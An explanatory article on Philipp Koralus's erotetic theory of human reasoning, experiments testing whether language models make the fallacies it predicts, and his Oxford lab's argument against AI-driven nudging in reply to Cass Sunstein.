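# Philipp Koralus on AI as a decentralized Socratic aid to human reasoning

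## A theory of reasoning built on questions, 2013–2023

Philipp Koralus is an Oxford philosopher of reasoning and the founding director of the university's Human-Centered AI Lab. He holds that AI systems should help people test their own judgments by asking them questions, and should not steer or persuade them. The proposal draws on an account of human reasoning he developed with several colleagues between 2013 and 2023.

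Koralus earned a PhD in philosophy and neuroscience at Princeton and has been a fellow at Washington University in St. Louis and Notre Dame's Institute for Advanced Study, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's profile, *Philipp Koralus*. At Oxford, he was Fulford Clarendon Professor of Philosophy and Cognitive Science before taking his present chair in philosophy and AI.

Koralus calls his account of reasoning the erotetic theory ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). Its central claim is that people treat incoming information as raising questions, then answer those questions as directly as they can. *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (Koralus and Mascarenhas, 2013) presented the first version, which covered inferences that depend on "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Reason and Inquiry* (Koralus, 2023) extended it to statements about "all" and "some", to probability and to decisions.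 The computer scientist Sean Moss co-wrote the second half of the book, and Vincent Wang and Beau Mount worked on one of its chapters.

From the start, the theory was meant to explain both why people make the same logical mistakes so predictably and how the same people can do science, mathematics and philosophy. Many accounts of fallacies explain the mistakes but struggle to explain this ability. If the mind simply follows a bad rule, it is hard to see how anyone would notice that the rule is bad. Daniel Hoek (2023), in *Review of Philipp Koralus’ Reason and Inquiry*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, describes this difficulty as an Achilles heel for many theories of fallacy. Koralus calls it "Plato's problem".

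### How a statement raises a question

The basic object in the theory is a view, a set of alternative states that a reasoner is choosing between. The 2013 paper uses the older term "mental model" for much the same thing. "John smokes" gives a view with one alternative, while "John or Mary smokes" gives a view with two, and a reasoner who holds the second view is in effect wondering which is the case.

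This draws on two ideas from the study of meaning. The first, from a school of linguistics called inquisitive semantics, is that an "or" statement raises a question as well as giving information. The second, from work on what makes sentences true, is that each alternative contains only what is needed to make the sentence true. A logic textbook lists three situations in which "P or Q" holds: both are true, only P is, or only Q is. The corresponding view has just two alternatives, P and Q, and the P alternative leaves open whether Q is also true. Most of the mistakes that the theory explains come from what the alternatives leave open.

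Hoek repeats the book's analogy, in which the current view appears on a screen and the reasoner holds a game controller with about ten buttons. Each button changes the view in a fixed way, and two of them are the most important.

Update takes in a new premise, and in the 2013 version it has two stages. The reasoner first treats the premise as an answer to the current question. If each alternative is a set of simple statements, the reasoner keeps only the alternatives that contain at least one statement found in every one of the new premise's alternatives. If none would survive, the premise evidently does not answer the question, and the reasoner skips this stage and keeps them all. The reasoner then adds the premise's content to the remaining alternatives.

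Inquire brings in a yes-or-no question. To inquire about P, the reasoner splits each alternative into a version with P and a version with not-P, and throws out any version that contradicts itself.

Koralus and Mascarenhas argue that people drop alternatives so quickly because an open question is uncomfortable. Other people expect an answer, and the reasoner has to keep several possibilities in mind, when people can hold perhaps five to seven at most. The book adds that people have to settle on something in order to act.

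### The ace and the queen

The standard illustration is a card problem. In the version in *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), a hand of several cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. The hand contains an ace. What, if anything, follows?

Most people answer that there is a queen. They are mistaken, because both premises would be true of a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen. The answer is wrong whether "or" means at least one of the two pairs or exactly one.

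According to the theory, the first premise gives the reasoner two alternatives to consider, ace-and-queen and king-and-jack. The second premise, "there is an ace", overlaps only with the first alternative, so Update removes the other. Only ace-and-queen is left, and the reasoner concludes that there is a queen.

Suppose the reasoner stops before the second premise and asks whether there is an ace. The ace-and-queen alternative already includes one. The king-and-jack alternative leaves the question open, so the reasoner splits it into two versions, one with an ace and one without. The second premise then removes only the version without an ace. The table compares the two routes.

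| Step | Answering at once | Asking about the ace first |
|---|---|---|
| Take in the first premise | ace+queen; king+jack | ace+queen; king+jack |
| Inquire: is there an ace? | (skipped) | ace+queen; ace+king+jack; king+jack with no ace |
| Update with "there is an ace" | ace+queen | ace+queen; ace+king+jack |
| Does every alternative contain a queen? | Yes | No |

From "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", nearly everyone concludes that there is a king, a valid inference called modus ponens. The theory explains it with the same two moves. The "if" statement gives the alternatives ace-and-king and no-ace, and the second premise removes no-ace, leaving "king". The conclusion is the same however many questions the reasoner asks beforehand. Asking whether there is an ace adds no alternatives, because both alternatives already specify this. Asking whether there is a king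 splits the no-ace alternative in two, but "there is an ace" then removes both parts.

People again make errors when they reason backwards from that "if" statement. When told that there is a king, they often conclude that there is an ace. "King" overlaps only with the ace-and-king alternative, so Update drops the no-ace alternative, even though a hand with a king and no ace fits everything the reasoner has been told. Asking first whether there is a king makes the reasoner consider that hand, which stops the inference.

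The theory also accounts for why people find some valid inferences harder than the card fallacy. From "John or Mary will come" and "John won't come", it follows that Mary will. But "John won't come" shares nothing with either alternative, so it cannot work as an answer. The reasoner is left with a contradictory alternative, in which John both comes and doesn't come, and needs a separate, effortful step to remove it. Koralus and Mascarenhas cite experiments in which people accepted this valid inference less often than the card fallacy, and found it easier when the negative premise came first.

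### How often people make the mistake

The card problem is based on a 2004 experiment by the psychologists Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird, which used a scenario about Jane kneeling by a fire and Mark standing at a window. Hoek reports that 90% of participants made the illusory inference, while Koralus and Mascarenhas put the figure at around 80%. By either figure, it is one of the more consistent errors in the study of reasoning.

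An explanation built to fit a known error gets only modest credit for fitting it. New predictions count for more, and the theory made at least two. The first is that people should make the mistake less often if they hear the premise "there is an ace" first, because they can't treat a statement as an answer before there is a question.

Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, tested this on two groups of 120 online workers. Each person solved four problems like the card example and four control problems, and wrote down what followed, if anything. With the "or" premise first, between 90% and 94% drew the illusory conclusion, depending on the cards. With the order reversed, 81% to 84% did. On the control problems, which did not invite the illusion, 13% or 14% of answers contained an invalid inference when the "or" premise came first.

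The drop is in the predicted direction and narrowly statistically significant (p just under 0.04), but it is much smaller than the 2013 rules alone predict, which is awkward for the theory. In the reversed order, those rules produce no mistake. The "or" premise does not answer anything, so the reasoner combines it with the ace and gets ace-and-queen or ace-king-and-jack, which is correct. Yet more than four in five people still said "queen". Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that these participants noticed that nothing new followed and went back over the premises in the other order. They may well be right, but the experiment did not check this, and the extra assumption has to account for far more of the answers than the order effect does.

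The theory's second prediction was a fallacy that, as far as Koralus and Mascarenhas knew, no other theory captured. It predicted that people would infer "if John comes, Mary will come" from "John and Mary will come to the party, or Bill and Sue will". All 20 participants in an online survey accepted the inference, including the 13 who got every control problem right. The sample was small, but a unanimous result is hard to attribute to chance.

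Mascarenhas and Koralus also found the same illusion in other sentences. About 82% of people inferred "Bill is coming" from "every boy or every girl is coming to the party" and "John is coming". The effect was weaker with "some", where around 40% of 977 participants accepted inferences such as "some firmicute produces endospores; clostridium is a firmicute; so clostridium produces endospores".

The main rival is Johnson-Laird's own mental model theory, from which Koralus and Mascarenhas took much. On that theory, people build models of the possibilities that a statement allows, but leave out much of what would be false in each one. They then match the second premise to the models it resembles, and in the card problem the matching model contains a queen. Both theories account for the basic error, but they give different reasons why people match at all. Mascarenhas and Koralus argue that, on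 the mental model account, matching should work equally well whichever premise comes first, which would leave the order effect unexplained. They allow that a revised mental model theory might explain it.

### Erotetic equilibrium

The card example suggests a general rule that asking more questions eliminates mistakes. Koralus and Mascarenhas proved a version of this rule. If a reasoner inquires about every simple statement in each premise just before taking in that premise, any conclusion the reasoner reaches is valid in classical logic.

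Update goes wrong when it drops an alternative because that alternative doesn't address a point. After the questioning, each alternative contains either the statement or its denial for every point the premise raises, so Update drops only those that contradict the premise, as a careful logician would. Koralus and Mascarenhas also proved a converse, that a reasoner with enough time and memory could reach every classically valid conclusion this way.

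Koralus calls the resulting condition erotetic equilibrium. A judgment is in equilibrium if the reasoner could still reach it whatever further questions came up. The conclusion "king" in the modus ponens example meets this standard, but "queen" in the card problem does not. The book contains roughly parallel theorems for its other domains, where probabilistic coherence and the economist's standard of rational choice replace logical validity. Koralus describes the picture as "quite Socratic", since a sound conclusion is one that can withstand any amount of hostile questioning. He later used the same idea as a test of whether a person's judgments are really their own.

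The guarantee covers only the step from premises to conclusion, so someone who starts from false premises can be in perfect equilibrium and still be wrong. The condition is also very hard to meet, because each new question can double the number of alternatives, and people soon lose track of them. "It is not the case that A and B and C" allows seven combinations, and in one experiment that Koralus and Mascarenhas cite, no participant could consistently list them all. Full questioning is sufficient for validity but not necessary, and in the card example a single well-chosen question was enough.

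No theorem can settle whether questions help real people, but a footnote in the 2013 paper offers a little evidence that they can. Earlier studies had found that asking people why their conclusion might be wrong reduced errors, while asking them why it was right did not. The theory would predict this, because only the first question prompts people to look for alternatives they have left out. The studies do not show, however, that a questioner can reliably bring people to equilibrium.

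Hoek found that the first of the book's soundness theorems is not quite true as printed. That chapter defines Update so that a reasoner can update with any view, including one that is not among the reasoner's commitments. A reasoner could therefore introduce an arbitrary claim and "conclude" it from premises that do not support it. The error does no lasting damage to the theory, since it can be fixed by letting Update take effect only when the new view is already among the commitments, and otherwise leaving everything unchanged. The book's fourth chapter includes this restriction, and Koralus confirmed to Hoek that he had meant it to apply. The 2013 proof avoids the problem because it counts everything that goes into Update as a premise.

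### From cards to probabilities and purchases

The book makes the ambitious claim that errors in probability and decision-making have the same source as the card fallacy. The best-known case is the conjunction fallacy. People read that Linda majored in philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most then rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. On the erotetic account, people treat the two options as alternatives and favor the feminist one because the description fits it better, much as they favored ace-and-queen. To handle probability in general, the book attaches numerical weights to the alternatives in a view.

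Choices can follow the same pattern. In a well-known example, a magazine offers an online subscription for $59, and either a print subscription or a combination of print and online for $125. Almost nobody wants print alone, but listing it makes people more likely to buy the combination. Koralus and Moss treat the choice as a question about which of the three options is best. Each possible answer is a pair of comparisons. For instance, "the combination is best" means that it beats online and that it beats print. The shopper sees at once that the combination beats print. Only one answer includes that fact, so the shopper discards the other two and settles on the combination without comparing it with the $59 option.

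The wording of a choice can have a similar effect. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica describe people who have set aside money for fun and see an entertaining video for sale. More of them buy it when the options are "buy" and "don't buy" than when the second option is to save the money for other purchases. The prospect of fun seems to settle the question in favor of buying, until the buyer remembers that unspent money can pay for fun later.

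Hoek is persuaded that at least some of these parallels are real, and considers the pattern probably the book's most significant empirical generalization. If it holds, Hoek argues, even readers who reject the rest of the theory should accept that people consider a definite set of alternatives at each stage of their reasoning and are under pressure to choose between them. Hoek also warns that each example fits the pattern only under particular assumptions. The subscription case, for instance, fits only if shoppers break "best" down into comparisons and notice the easy one first.

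Mascarenhas, the theory's co-founder, raised a more specific challenge. Under the 2013 rules, a premise counts as an answer when it shares a piece with one of the alternatives. Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas (2022), in *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction*, had one group of people rate how strongly pairs of sentences were causally connected, and gave a second group illusory inference problems with the same material. The ratings predicted the second group's mistakes almost perfectly. So a premise can cause the illusion by making one alternative seem more likely, even if the two share no piece. Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas conclude that every existing account of the illusion needs substantial changes, and they sketch a replacement in which people prefer the alternative that the evidence best supports, in the Bayesian sense. Their proposal, which also covers the Linda problem, keeps the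 competing alternatives but drops the overlap rule used in the card example. That seems a more serious problem for the 2013 theory than the order effect.

### The cost of covering everything

Hoek objects most strongly to the theory's complexity. The chapters on quantifiers and on probability each require an overhaul of the formal system, and by then single definitions run to half a page. Hoek writes that "the model's complexity grows exponentially as its coverage increases linearly". Hoek wonders whether a simpler theory would have explained more, and does not think the book delivers the single theory of all human reasoning it aims for.

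The theory's complexity also weakens the evidence for it. To derive a prediction from the theory, someone has to decide how people translate the sentences into views, which operations they perform, and in what order. The book uses more than one translation for "if" statements, depending on the inference. This freedom makes it easier to fit the theory to known fallacies, which make up most of the book's examples, so a good fit is less impressive than it looks. The core idea has better support than the full system because the early, simple version predicted both the order effect and the party example.

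Hoek adds that the notation is confusing and the derivations sometimes rest on hidden assumptions, so readers can hardly check the book's claims or try out the final model themselves. By then, Koralus and Moss were developing a companion Python package that calculates the theory's inferences automatically.

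## Testing language models for human fallacies, 2023–2025

The erotetic theory holds that sound and unsound reasoning share one mechanism. If so, a system that learns to imitate sound reasoning should pick up the unsound kind too. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica applied this idea to large language models in March 2023. These models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and even if most of it is sensible, the theory implies that this does little to prevent fallacies. A model that has learned from many correct examples to treat a new premise as an answer, as people do in modus ponens, will do the same in the card problem and conclude that there is a queen. If human mistakes came from special-purpose shortcuts instead, a model trained mostly on good reasoning would be less likely to acquire them.

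### Sixty-one problems and three models

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 61 problems taken from the main examples in *Reason and Inquiry*. These included the card problem, the Linda problem and the magazine subscriptions, as well as inferences that people usually get right. They reworded some of the problems, partly in case the originals were in the models' training data.

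The researchers gave each model every problem in two forms. In the production test, they asked what, if anything, followed. In the endorsement test, they supplied the answer that the theory predicts and asked whether it followed.

| Share of the 61 problems | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the production test | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Correct in the endorsement test | 48% | 52% | 72% |
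| Correct in both | 30% | 30% | 59% |
| Predicted fallacy produced | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Predicted fallacy endorsed | 18% | 23% | 20% |

GPT-3 produced the predicted fallacy on 11 problems, GPT-3.5 on 20 and GPT-4 on 21. How often the models endorsed predicted fallacies did not change significantly, so the evidence that more advanced models make more human-like mistakes comes only from the production test. GPT-4 was also right in both tests about twice as often as either earlier model.

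GPT-4 improved while still producing as many fallacies because its other mistakes nearly disappeared. The published percentages imply that predicted fallacies made up about 40% of GPT-3's wrong answers in the production test, about 60% of GPT-3.5's and about 95% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanation for its wrong answer about Jane and the fire also resembled the theory. It said that Jane was kneeling by the fire, which made the first part of the "or" statement true, and so she was also looking at the TV.

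These results come from three models made by one company, and the marking may have exaggerated the rise. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica counted an answer as correct if it stated the right conclusion anywhere, whatever the justification. They acknowledge that this favored GPT-3, which often gave the right conclusion alongside nonsense.

### Prompting a model to ask questions

The theory also suggests that raising more questions should block the fallacies. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica took the problems on which each model had made the most basic kind of predicted error and tried two new prompts. With the control prompt, they told the model to reason step by step. With the erotetic prompt, they told it to list the premises, turn each one into a question, treat the questions as possible alternatives, and then reason step by step while keeping track of them.

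With GPT-3.5, the erotetic prompt blocked 14 of 17 errors, while the control prompt blocked 4. The erotetic prompt had no advantage with the other two models. Each prompt blocked 4 of 8 errors in GPT-3, and in GPT-4 the erotetic prompt blocked 7 of 19, while the control blocked 8.

The evidence for the remedy is weak, because it worked in only one case out of three and did not help the most capable model. The experiment also had no condition that repeated the original prompt, so some of the errors might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, though this would not explain the gap between the two prompts in GPT-3.5. Because the model put the questions to itself, the experiment does not show whether a model's questions can help a person.

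### Generating problems by computer

A set of 61 published examples is small, and models may have seen many of them. In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used PyETR, the companion Python package that computes the theory's predictions, to generate 383 new problems, which they gave to 38 models. Koralus, Moss and Wang-Maścianica were among the co-authors.

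The generator starts with a bank of premises from the book, such as those of modus ponens and the card fallacy. It picks one at random and alters it, for instance by negating a statement, adding an alternative or replacing a named thing with "every" or "some". It keeps adding premises until the problem contains 4 to 11 simple statements and the theory predicts a single definite conclusion that does not logically follow. The researchers put the problems into words using 12 themes, such as alchemy and newly discovered planets, so that models could not rely on familiar examples.

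In one problem, the first premise is that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye. The second is that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. It doesn't follow that moon 2 is visible, because the first premise is true whether or not it is. But the book's version of Update favors the alternative that shares the most statements with the new premise, which here is the one in which moon 2 is visible. The theory therefore predicts that people will conclude that moon 2 is visible. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew that conclusion.

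The models answered in ordinary English. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each answer into PyETR's notation without seeing the premises, and software then checked whether the conclusion followed logically and whether the theory predicted it.

### A larger share of the errors

Richardson and colleagues' main measure is the fallacy rate:

fallacy rate = predicted fallacies ÷ all logically wrong answers

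The rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that are predicted fallacies, and it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the model gives. A model with 50 predicted fallacies among 100 wrong answers has a rate of 50%. One with 60 among 200 has a rate of 30%, even though it produced more fallacies.

Across the 38 models, the fallacy rate tended to rise with a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The rank correlation was 0.360 (p = 0.0265), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The association is modest, and a straight-line fit accounts for only about 13% of the variation between models. Voters may also reward qualities other than reasoning, but Richardson and colleagues found a significant rank correlation in the same direction when they used benchmark results or estimated training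 compute instead.

On average, models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%, and correctness had essentially no correlation with Chatbot Arena score. The average is a poor guide to ordinary use because the generator kept only problems on which the theory predicts a mistake. The marking was lenient in that it counted any conclusion that follows from the premises as correct, so a model could succeed just by repeating a premise.

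The researchers also found no significant link between a model's score and its absolute number of predicted fallacies. This is a little puzzling, because if stronger models make as many errors as weaker ones, and more of those errors are predicted fallacies, the number of fallacies should rise too. Most likely, the trend is too weak or the data too noisy for the rise to show up among 38 models.

The paper's claims became more careful. The introduction to the June 2025 version described stronger models as "significantly more likely to commit human-like reasoning errors", which the data do not show. The version for a 2026 machine learning conference, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026), has a more neutral title, and its abstract focuses more on the kinds of errors models make than on how often they make them.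 The Oxford lab's project page, which traces the work back to Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, still uses the earlier title.

### How human are the errors?

Richardson and colleagues call an error human-like when PyETR predicts it. They did not give the 383 problems to people, so the label is only as accurate as the theory behind PyETR. Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas have challenged the idea that overlap between statements drives the human illusion. If they are right, people may not make some of the errors that PyETR predicts.

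The results for premise order raise a similar doubt. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, between 20% and 88% of the predicted fallacies became correct answers, depending on the model, with a statistically significant effect in 27 of the 38 models. People show an order effect too, but in Mascarenhas and Koralus's experiment it removed only about a tenth of the illusory answers. The two studies used different problems, and some of the models' errors might have disappeared if the same question had been asked again unchanged. Still, the models may follow the theory's rules more closely than people do.

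Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the study also leaves the cause open, and suggest that stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning that contains these fallacies. This is a serious rival to Koralus's explanation that a model could learn the bad inferences from good ones alone. To test between the two, someone would have to train a model on text without the fallacies and see whether they appeared anyway. Neither the 2023 study nor the 2025 one controlled what the models learned from.

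Finally, the models could do little reasoning before answering. Richardson and colleagues limited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to 2,400 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). The example prompts in the revised paper also told models to "answer immediately". According to the erotetic theory, answering in haste should produce fallacies.

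Even so, statistics from the reversal test imply that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, committed only two predicted fallacies on the whole set, compared with about 25 for GPT-4.5 and about 110 for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 2025 trend may therefore not hold for models that reason at length.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have used other problems, so they provide only indirect evidence about the erotetic fallacies. Several provide evidence against the broad idea that models come to reason like people as they improve.

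*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one problem, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. People said no to problems like this about 88% of the time, although neither answer follows in strict logic. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the textbook logic of "if" and missed the everyday reading. Another eight took "if" to mean "if and only if" everywhere, including in sentences that people often don't read that way, such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven".

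Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found a similar lean towards formal logic in four open-weight reasoning models. The models almost always accepted the inference from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", which is valid in classical logic but which hardly anyone would make in conversation. Models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgment when told to think step by step. However, specialists in logic decided which inferences counted as acceptable in everyday life, and Ozeki and colleagues note that these labels still need a large-scale check against ordinary people's judgments.

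A model that leans towards formal logic can still be biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on classic decision biases. The reasoning models were no less biased, and longer thinking did not reliably reduce bias. Only anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it, ran in the same direction as in humans.

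The conjunction fallacy, which the erotetic theory does cover, can also persist in a model that appears to have overcome it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports tests of a model called Jev on a Linda-type problem. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times, which suggests that it had learned the famous example without learning the principle. This is only one model, but the result shows why generated problems like PyETR's are useful.

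On this evidence, the 2025 result is best read as a finding about how models released by early that year reason when they answer quickly. Newer models can reason more formally than people on one task and still commit a familiar human fallacy on another. It is unclear how often they commit the erotetic fallacies when they have time to think, and rerunning the 383 problems without the token limit would test this directly.

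### An adviser with the same blind spots

A second opinion is most useful when the adviser makes different mistakes from the person asking. If someone wrongly concludes that there is a queen and an AI adviser agrees, the person becomes more confident in an error they needed the adviser to catch.

GPT-4 endorsed predicted fallacies less often than it produced them, so asking it to check a conclusion may have been safer than asking it for one. But it still endorsed them on a fifth of the 61 problems. Because of the order effect, a user who presents the premises in the order that misled them may also lead the model into the same mistake.

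## The Oxford lab and the argument against AI nudging, 2024–2025

In 2024, Koralus founded the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) within Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. His work then turned from how language models reason to how they affect the reasoning of people who rely on them. The Cosmos Institute, a new American nonprofit that trains technologists in philosophy, funded the lab. According to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, Cosmos also endowed Koralus's chair, the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI.

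The chair is named after Brendan McCord, a former submarine officer who built and sold two AI companies and who founded and chairs Cosmos. His interviewer in *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025) points out that he has put his own money into the work. McCord argues there that some questions about AI will never fit a company's business model. One of his examples is the work of Joel Lehman, a former OpenAI researcher who came to the lab to study how machines could help people cultivate virtue.

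The lab describes its aim as a "philosophy-to-code pipeline", in which philosophers and engineers turn ideas such as autonomy into open-source software. PyETR is one of its projects. Several people HAI Lab lists are Cosmos fellows, including Ryan Kearns and Vincent Wang-Maścianica, who worked on the language model experiments.

Koralus and McCord also teach a graduate seminar together. The syllabus for *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar* (Koralus and McCord, 2025) pairs older texts with speakers who build AI. One week, for example, combines work by the economist Friedrich Hayek with a speaker from the image-generation company Midjourney. In the last week, students work on applications for Cosmos grants. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the first annual Cosmos lecture in late 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the lecture in May 2026, on keeping one's mental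 autonomy as AI becomes more powerful. Clark is a founding fellow of Cosmos, according to the Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture* (2026).

Cosmos grants to Oxford also supported the lab's central philosophical paper, *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025). Koralus acknowledges the grants in the paper and declares no conflict of interest. He is also a senior research fellow at Cosmos. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and the theory of questions behind it is a decade older than Cosmos. But the paper's political values are close to the funder's. In its mission statement, Cosmos envisions technology that "enhances reason, decentralization, and human autonomy" (quoted in Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* when the lab opened).

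### Losing agency or losing autonomy

The paper starts from a dilemma between agency and autonomy. Koralus defines agency as the ability to take effective means to one's ends, and autonomy as self-rule, or ownership of one's judgments about what is so and what to do. People who refuse AI help risk their agency, because modern life presents more choices than they can handle and their competitors will accept the help. But if they accept it, they risk their autonomy, because software then determines which options they see and how those options look. Koralus calls the result "autocomplete for life", a phrase he credits to McCord.

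This can happen without anyone intending it. In a January 2026 lecture, included in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI* (2026), Koralus pointed out that people gain more from AI the higher up they use it in their chain of judgment. Giving a system a broad goal often works better than micromanaging it, and asking it for alternatives to consider seems sensible. At some point, though, the resulting judgment is no longer the user's. Koralus sees a small version of this in social media, where people who never planned to watch cat videos find they have spent half an hour on them.

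One appealing option is to build AI that improves people's well-being and leaves them free to choose otherwise. Koralus thinks governments have already tried this approach on a small scale, by nudging. A nudge alters behavior by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them. For example, an employer might enroll staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "choice architecture" for the defaults, wording and order of the options people are given.

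### Sunstein's defense of nudges

Sunstein summarized the case for nudging in a 2015 Verfassungsblog post, *The Ethics of Nudging*. He argued that it is pointless to object to nudges in general because nobody can avoid them, and that many are good for people, whether the standard is welfare, autonomy or dignity.

The first claim rests on ordinary examples. Any shop puts some products where customers see them first, and any menu lists its dishes in some order. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, points out that governments can't avoid nudging either, since much of contract law consists of default rules that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Leaving things to custom doesn't avoid nudging, because Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, holds that traditions, markets and even the weather nudge people.

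Sunstein's favorite example for the second claim is a GPS, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen and imposes no penalty for ignoring it. Most drivers would say it adds to their agency. A sensible default can also support autonomy by freeing people to spend their time on what matters to them.

Sunstein objects to nudges with illicit ends, such as a rule that counts voters as supporters of the incumbent unless they say otherwise. He also wants nudges to be transparent, open to public scrutiny and free of manipulation. He discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans in which large majorities accepted most of the nudges, including warning pictures on cigarette packs. But fewer than half of the Americans accepted automatic organ donor registration or an automatic carbon fee on flights. Sunstein's explanation is that people dislike having their inertia used against them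 when the choice is moral or expensive.

More recently, Sunstein has argued that AI could fix a weakness of nudges, which is that they treat everyone alike. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have less effect on people with poor self-control, who need them most, than on people who don't need them. People in one large sample said they would pay, on average, about $1 to avoid seeing the labels. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, proposes AI "choice engines", which would learn about a person's needs and recommend a car, a pension or a refrigerator. He warns that such systems could be biased themselves, or could serve companies that want to exploit their customers, and calls for legal safeguards.

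### Defaults, frames and old cities

Koralus begins his reply with Sunstein's own limits on nudging, which require each nudge to have a legitimate aim, be transparent and avoid manipulation. Someone therefore has to judge each nudge case by case, as with any other policy, rather than accept it just because it is a nudge.

He then challenges the claim that nudges are inevitable. A pension plan has three options: enroll staff unless they opt out, enroll them only if they opt in, or make them choose before they can go on. The first two are nudges. The third need not be, although forcing people to fill in a form is mildly coercive, and the order of the answers could still favor one of them. Koralus concedes that nobody could make an active choice about everything, so some defaults have to stay.

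He doesn't accept that framing affects every choice. Researchers work hard to find wordings that reliably change what people choose, and many equivalent wordings make little difference. Some framing effects also fade with practice. The endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because they own it, weakens as they gain experience trading.

Even where a frame does influence people, Koralus denies that this makes it choice architecture. Many old cities grew street by street with no overall plan, and calling the result "urban planning" would hide the difference between a city that somebody designed and one that nobody did. Koralus thinks Sunstein's vocabulary hides the same difference when Sunstein counts a romantic moon as choice architecture. Sunstein also doubts that there is a coherent distinction between acting and failing to act, which would put a default that officials left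 alone on a par with one they designed. Koralus answers that any government short of a totalitarian one needs that distinction, because there are many things it may neither do nor prevent.

Much of this is a dispute about words. Sunstein can agree that nobody designed the moon and still say that it affects people's choices. For AI, his point about inevitability looks stronger than Koralus allows. An old city may have had no planner, but a company designs every AI assistant, and the assistant has to mention some options first and leave others out. So would the questioning assistant that Koralus proposes. Koralus's better arguments are about who controls the design and how it affects people over time.

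### Why a good default can still do harm

Koralus argues that some unplanned orders, such as science and markets, deserve special respect because they correct their own mistakes. No central office decides scientific conclusions, and researchers choose their own problems and criticize one another's results. In most markets, prices emerge as buyers and sellers respond to their own circumstances, without anyone setting them. Koralus calls this decentralized adaptive learning. Because the world keeps changing, he values the process of correction above any result it has produced so far.

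This changes what there is to ask about a nudge. Besides asking whether a default is good for people now, a planner should ask what it does to their ability to notice when it stops being good. Koralus works through the case of pensions:

1. For much of the 20th century, many employers in Europe and the United States promised a pension linked to salary. Employees could sensibly take what they were given and not think about it.
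2. Pension reforms then shifted the planning onto employees, and the old habit became a bad one. Automatic enrollment was a reasonable response, much like a diversion sign after a road closure.
3. But the old system had probably contributed to the problem, by taking long-term planning out of people's hands and leaving them less able to adapt.
4. The new default could do the same. It usually puts savings into index funds, which hold shares in a broad range of listed companies. These could become a worse choice if so much passive money destabilized markets, or if privately owned AI companies took most of the economy's gains.

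Koralus says he isn't predicting any of these problems, and he admits that decentralized systems can have bad incentives and resist new ideas. His argument is weakest at the third step, for which he offers no evidence. Employees who never open the paperwork learn nothing about investing under an opt-in system either, and they may reach retirement with no savings. The example raises a good question for planners, but it doesn't show that defaults make people worse at planning.

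### Nudges for one person at a time

Koralus thinks the case against nudging becomes much stronger when AI tailors the nudges and people consult AI about nearly everything. He first asks whom the system works for. A health agency may put a gruesome warning on a soda can, but few people would buy an assistant that showed them warnings they hate. He infers that many AI nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the system. This is a fair point about nudges that people wouldn't choose for themselves, but the inference seems too quick. People do pay for apps that block distracting websites, and some might well want an assistant that keeps warning them about sugar.

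His next objection concerns accountability. Everyone can see a warning label on a can and argue about whether it belongs there. If an AI system shows the warning to one person and not to another, they have no shared experience to argue about. A notice that the system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would help no more than a cookie banner. Since Sunstein requires nudges to be transparent, Koralus concludes that personalized nudges fail Sunstein's test. Regulators could reply that they can audit software, for instance by posing as many different users and comparing the answers. That would help officials detect a policy, but ordinary citizens would still depend on them to report it.

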